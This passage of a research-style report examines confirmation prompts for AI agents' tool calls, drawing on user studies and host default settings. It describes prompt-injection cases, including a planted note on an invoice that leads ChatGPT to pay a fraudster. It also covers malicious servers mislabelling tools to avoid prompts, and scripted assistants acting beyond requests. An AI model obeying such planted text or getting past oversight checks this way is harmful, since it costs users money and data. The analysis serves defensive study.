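Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if all hosts or servers changed their defaults. The table shows the results for the 25 open-source applications. Its last column covers tools that the program flagged as possibly destructive but the models classified as non-destructive.

| Default | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User must approve a non-destructive tool |
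|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would help in only 4% of pairs because most destructive tools never ask a question for the host to relay.

Prompting for every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive works far better, because a missing label then triggers a prompt. The remaining 5.4% are tools with a label that exempts them, as `pay_invoice` would be if its developer had marked it non-destructive. Exempting only tools labelled read-only would catch it, but would also produce more prompts. The 5.4% is also too low because it covers only the tools that the program flagged. Adding the ones it missed raises the figure for all hosts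 to at least 10.6%.

The drawback is that the user also gets a prompt in 82.6% of the pairs with a non-destructive flagged tool, up from 32.5%. That figure leaves out most ordinary reads, such as `list_invoices`, because the program didn't flag them. Many of these reads have no labels, so they would add more prompts. Among the 2,766 tools on the servers that Afsar got running, 58.8% had no safety annotations. Each server had labels on either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122). If the invoicing company's server were one of the 122 without labels, the bookkeeper would have to approve every search for an invoice.

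Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that 26.0% had no annotations. One publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in every annotation on them. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations. More annotations would reduce the number of confirmation prompts, but a publisher that applies the same annotations to thousands of tools may not have considered each one.

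Making every destructive tool fail closed would eliminate unapproved calls, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal because most applications can't relay the question. Some of those refusals would come after the user had approved the call in the host's own dialog, which the server can't detect. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare to the server that it obtains human approval. The server could then skip its own question if the host has asked the user, and refuse the call if neither has asked.

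### When the server is dishonest

All of these figures assume that the server is honest and that the danger comes from planted text or a model's mistake. If the server's operator is the attacker, confirmation on the server's side is worthless. Servers currently ask for confirmation or refuse the call in 3.3% of the application pairs. Without that protection, the unapproved share rises from 60.7% to 64.0%, the share of applications (16 of 25) that have no approval step.

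A dishonest operator can also label a destructive tool as read-only and non-destructive. VS Code doesn't prompt for tools marked read-only, and Codex CLI doesn't prompt for tools with both labels. As a result, 18 of the 25 applications (72%) would run the call without approval. Crush, Gemini CLI, Kimi Code CLI, Continue, Zed and Jan would still prompt, and Qwen Code would still use its classifier. These figures follow from the default settings that Yao and colleagues recorded, but nobody has tested them with servers that mislabel their tools.

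The rule that cuts the unapproved share to 5.4% would not protect against such a server, which could mark all its tools as safe and never trigger a prompt. If the six applications that now prompt regardless of labels adopted the rule, their users would be worse off. The rule therefore suits only servers that an administrator has vetted.

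## When the user approves a harmful action

A host that asks for confirmation before every write can still send money to the account ending in 9032, because the bookkeeper may approve the transfer. People approve harmful calls for different reasons, and a measure that addresses one reason may not help with the others.

### How a harmful call gets approved

| What goes wrong | In the bookkeeper's case | Can a better prompt help? |
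|---|---|---|
| The user approves by habit | They have clicked "Approve" all morning and don't read this prompt | Somewhat, if prompts are rarer |
| The summary is misleading | They read "Paying the supplier invoice", with no mention of a new account | Yes |
| The user can't judge the arguments | They read "ending 9032" but don't know the supplier's account number | Yes, if it also shows the account paid last time |
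| An earlier approval still applies | They ticked "Remember" when they paid invoice 1041 | No, because no prompt appears |
| The user wants the harmful result | The account ending in 9032 is their own | No |
| The server does something else | They approve a payment to 4471, and the server's operator pays 9032 | No |

Anthropic calls it *approval fatigue* when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In a follow-up survey of 107 practitioners, who could pick more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is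 probably higher, since people rarely overstate their carelessness.

Reading a confirmation prompt carefully doesn't protect the user if the prompt misdescribes the action. In an example from *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends the money. A host that takes its wording from the button instead of the call itself asks the user to approve "Save draft", which is what the user wanted.

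An accurate prompt can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Software can also apply an old approval too broadly. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern" and reports that some of the dangerous actions its classifier missed resembled something the user had approved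 earlier.

A confirmation prompt cannot stop a bookkeeper who is stealing, but it can help an honest one who has entered the wrong account number because of a forged email, if it shows that the firm has never paid that account. A malicious tool server operator can also receive a correct tool call and send the money elsewhere. In that case, the bookkeeper may have read an accurate prompt and made the right decision.

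### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who refuses only that call approves 99.9% of them, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never reads the prompts. Users who reject 3% are probably rejecting many harmless calls, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way.

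Anthropic accepts that most prompts are for safe, routine commands, but it thinks an approval rate this high suggests that users approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That comparison is weak evidence about security, because a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command does.

Better evidence of carelessness would be that people approve harmful calls almost as often as harmless ones, or that they stop distinguishing between them as they see more prompts. Approving a call faster than anyone could read it would also suggest carelessness. Ordinary logs can't show whether people distinguish harmful calls from harmless ones, because nobody knows which of the approved calls were harmful, so researchers have to plant harmful calls.

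Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. They worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring, and the command appeared in a permission prompt partway through. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

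Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts in ordinary use. The early figure is well above that, so those testers were paying some attention. The later figure is close to it, as one would expect if testers had stopped telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The comparison is rough because it involves different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

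The testers had none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the result to support making its classifier the default. Even so, sensible trust does not easily explain an 86% approval rate for clearly dangerous commands.

Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode. If users tend to choose manual approval for riskier work, that would explain some of the difference.

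Trust can also grow for good reasons, as when an assistant has been right for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tries to distinguish earned trust from habit in people who review code written by AI agents. Reviewers with earned trust might approve more code but should inspect it just as thoroughly. Instead, as approval rates rose, reviewers commented 28% less, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The paper argues that habit is the better explanation, though some of the reduced effort may have been reasonable.

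### Asking less often isn't enough

Fatigue doesn't fully explain why people approve harmful actions, because they don't necessarily catch more of them when they have fewer prompts to answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three permission designs on 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

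| Who decided when to ask | Average number of prompts | Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant always asked | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model cleared eight requested actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not make people more selective. The third group could have ruled out whole categories, such as spending money, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved most of the actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The comparison with this group is less reliable than the other comparison because Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group.

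People may have welcomed some of the extra actions, so these rates aren't error rates. When prompted for every action, 88% of people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. People distinguished between actions even though they spent an average of only about eight seconds on each.

### What helps people notice

The content of a confirmation prompt seems to matter more than its frequency. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested this with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve six safe and six unsafe actions. In one example, the user wants an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note in a supplier's record leads the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the assistant then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the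 recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the assistant made the file.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
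| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding information accounted for most of the improvement. Whether arranging it around the consequence helped is uncertain, since the adjusted difference could be anywhere from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. The volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and half of those requests were unsafe, so a bookkeeper who gets one bad request a year would probably do worse.

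The paper cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings as evidence that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

Interrupting users helps them notice an attack, but not often enough to rely on. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks with compromised agents, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. With a single notice at the start, people spotted something 8.6% of the time. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25.0%. These figures are approximate because the paper is inconsistent about how many people were in each group.

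The alert helped most where people could check the problem easily. In a web search task, it raised the share of participants who noticed the problem from 9.8% to 50%. In a travel task, where a poisoned tool description inflated a competitor's price, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Checking a supplier's bank details is probably more like the travel task, unless the host shows the old account number next to the new one. Technical experts did no better than other participants. Some people trusted the agent more because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

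People can also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's programming work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A bookkeeper who checks an invoice's number, amount and due date may feel just as sure, even if another payment detail is wrong.

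Oversight does have benefits. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people using manipulative websites on their own with people watching recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the same sites. By the paper's figures, oversight improved the avoidance rate for 10 of 16 kinds of manipulation, left it unchanged for four and lowered it for two. The study had only 22 participants, so each rate is based on about eleven people. Participants watching the agent almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before it placed an order. Otherwise they tended to follow the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page.

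### How many harmful calls get through

A hypothetical example shows how these approval rates affect the whole system. Suppose screening stops 80% of 1,000 harmful calls, 90% of the remaining calls trigger a prompt, and users approve 90% of those prompts.

- Calls that get past screening: 1,000 × 0.20 = 200
- Calls that run without a prompt: 200 × 0.10 = 20
- Calls that run after the user approves them: 200 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 162
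- Total that run: 20 + 162 = 182

The prompts stop only 18 calls. If users approved half of the harmful calls instead of 90%, the total would fall to 20 + 90 = 110. The table compares this with two other changes, each made on its own.

| Change | Harmful calls that run |
|---|---|
| None | 182 |
| Every call that gets past screening triggers a prompt | 180 |
| Users approve half of the harmful calls | 110 |
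| Screening stops 90% instead of 80% | 91 |

Prompting for the last 20 calls achieves almost nothing while users approve nearly everything. It becomes worthwhile only if people read the prompts.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so that users can recognize a harmful call that gets past screening as easily as any other harmful call. A persuasive attack breaks this assumption. If the note on the invoice reads like an ordinary change of bank details, the classifier may accept it for the same reason the bookkeeper does.

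In an extreme case, 800 of the 1,000 attacks are crude and 200 are persuasive. Screening stops every crude one and misses every persuasive one, so it still scores 80%. Users tested separately on all 1,000 would also refuse the crude ones and approve the persuasive ones, for an approval rate of 20%. With both safeguards in place, all 200 persuasive attacks would run, 20 without a prompt and 180 with the user's approval. Multiplying the rates would predict only 56 (20 without a prompt and 36 approved), because the 20% approval rate counts refusals of crude attacks that screening has already stopped.

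Anthropic's experiment, which compared testers' decisions with its classifier's on the same commands, offers some evidence of this overlap. Its counts imply that the testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked (800 of 937) and 95% of those it missed (110 of 116). The second group is small, and the commands weren't written to persuade anyone, whereas a real attacker would try to fool both the classifier and the user.

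### Limiting the damage

Some harmful calls will get through, so the remaining protection is to limit what each one can do. Most of the measures below work against planted text and honest mistakes, but they work against a malicious server only if somebody other than the server enforces them.

| Measure | Against planted text or a mistake | Against a malicious server |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call instead of asking | Works if the host recognizes the danger | Doesn't help if the call looks harmless |
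| Ask less often, with better prompts | Helps somewhat | Doesn't help if the call looks harmless |
| Save a draft or delay sending | Works if somebody checks it in time | Works only if the bank holds the payment |
| Undo the action | Depends on the action | Works only through a backup or service the operator can't control |
| Cap spending | Limits the loss | Works only if the bank enforces the cap |
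| Narrow and revocable credentials | Limit what a call can do | Work if the bank enforces the limits |
| Require a second approver | Helps if that person checks independently | Works only if they approve the payment at the bank |

**Blocking** an action prevents the user from approving it by mistake. OpenAI already does this for some especially risky actions. Claude Code's "hard denies" include sending code or secrets outside the organization. Its classifier should never approve these, and a user who wants one anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested its monitor without a human reviewer. Blocking every action that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess cut the unsafe actions carried out by one agent from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

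**Better prompts** are hard to combine with broad coverage. The rule that would close most of the gap in hosts' defaults would also make users approve many more harmless calls, Yao and colleagues calculated. Another approach is to predict the user's decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed users about their permission decisions so that software could make some of those decisions for them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference, in which case software trained on them would learn to repeat careless approvals.

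A host can also ask for confirmation only when an action affects other people. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on the classifier for all of their own coding, but goes back to manual approval when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work.

**Drafts and delays** let the user review an action again when they are no longer in the middle of a task. An assistant can draft an email without being able to send it, and the invoicing service can prepare a batch of payments for someone to release at the end of the day. The delay achieves nothing if the bookkeeper releases the batch as automatically as they approved each call. A malicious operator with direct access to the firm's bank account could also bypass the batch and make payments immediately.

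Whether the user can undo an action depends on what it was. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. This works well for files. A bank may be unable to recover a payment once the recipient has moved the money. Nobody can undo the disclosure of private data, because the recipient may have kept a copy.

A **spending cap** limits the loss even if nobody recognizes the attack. A cap of £2,000 per payment would allow a fraudulent payment of £1,850, but a weekly cap of £5,000 would block it if the firm had already made two payments of that size that week. ChatGPT could count only the payments that it requests, so the bank has to enforce any cap meant to restrain a dishonest server.

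**Narrow credentials** are the most useful of these measures against a malicious server. If the bank lets the invoicing service pay only a fixed list of suppliers, the server's operator can't pay anyone else, whatever the bookkeeper approved. TechTargetジャパン's *頻繁な承認が生む“確認疲れ” 「MCP」を安全に使う権限管理とは* (2026), a Japanese trade article on managing MCP permissions, describes RFC 8693, a standard that lets a system divide up an agent's permissions by exchanging one access token for another. According to the article, asking the user before every important operation also leads to fatigue. Narrow permissions need no decision from the user at the moment of payment. Revoking these permissions stops further payments but doesn't recover money or data already taken.

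A **second approver** is the only measure on the list aimed at a dishonest user. It also helps with mistakes, but only a little if the second person is no more careful than the first. In the calculation above, a second person who also approved 90% of the harmful calls would reduce the 162 approved calls to about 146. The reduction could be even smaller if both people read the same persuasive explanation. The firm's director would be a better check if they approved payments in the bank's own app and compared each account with the firm's records.

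### Who is responsible

OpenAI's help page makes the customer responsible for checking a server: "You are responsible for vetting and verifying the suitability of custom apps". The customer must decide whether an app is appropriate even when OpenAI has reviewed it for its own registry. Under the developer guide, users should also carefully review the input of each write. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems.

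Makers of development kits also expect others to check the server. They told researchers who had reported weaknesses in the kits that this was up to the host or the user. The check is therefore often left to a user, such as a bookkeeper, who knows the least about how the system works.

These documents describe who should check what, but not who bears the loss if £1,850 is stolen. That would depend on the firm's contracts with OpenAI, the invoicing company and its bank, and on payment law.

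One objection to confirmation is that it shifts blame to users without protecting them much. Anthropic writes that permission prompts place "the review burden on users", who may face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If a company knows that most people approve even clearly dangerous commands, its prompt is a poor safeguard but still records the user's consent. Li and colleagues attribute the failures they observed to users' mistaken ideas of how agents work, not to carelessness.

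The usual reply is that asking preserves the user's control. OpenAI says it warns users about unverified links because "we want to keep you in control". Some decisions do belong to the user, because a classifier can't determine whether the firm wants to pay a disputed invoice. People also seem to want the choice. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and 22.4% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues refuse to give blanket permission.

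Replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer can leave users with little insight or control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and this kind of reviewer.

Users can feel in control without being protected. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control, including the group that let the most unrequested actions through.

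The argument about control is a good reason to ask the user, but it doesn't justify holding them responsible for everything they approve. Holding the user responsible seems fair when the prompt showed the relevant facts and the user had a realistic way to check them. If the prompt hid the account number behind an expandable panel, the host's maker shares the responsibility because it decided what to hide. If the bookkeeper correctly approves a payment and a malicious operator diverts it, the approval was not the mistake, although the person who connected the server may have to explain why they trusted it.

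### The bookkeeper approves invoice 1042

The bookkeeper has already approved two correct payments of £1,850 this week. On Friday afternoon, they ask ChatGPT to pay whatever is still due. ChatGPT reads invoice 1042, accepts the note about the new account and requests a call to `pay_invoice`. The prompt reads "Paying the supplier invoice that is due this week, as you requested." The bookkeeper clicks "Approve" without opening the panel underneath, which shows the account number.

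The invoicing server is not malicious, so it carries out the call as specified, sending £1,850 to the account ending in 9032 and marking the invoice as paid. ChatGPT correctly tells the bookkeeper that the payment has gone through.

Two weeks later, the supplier phones to ask for its money. The bookkeeper opens the record of the tool call, finds the wrong account number and traces it to the note on the invoice. The firm suspends the invoicing service's access to its bank account and asks the bank to recover the payment, but the fraudster has had two weeks to move the money.

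If the bank had let the service pay only known suppliers, the bank would have refused the payment on Friday. A weekly cap of £5,000 would also have stopped it, though only because of the two earlier payments. If the bank had held the payment until Monday, the director could have compared the account with the firm's records before releasing it. The firm had none of these safeguards, and it still owes the supplier £1,850.
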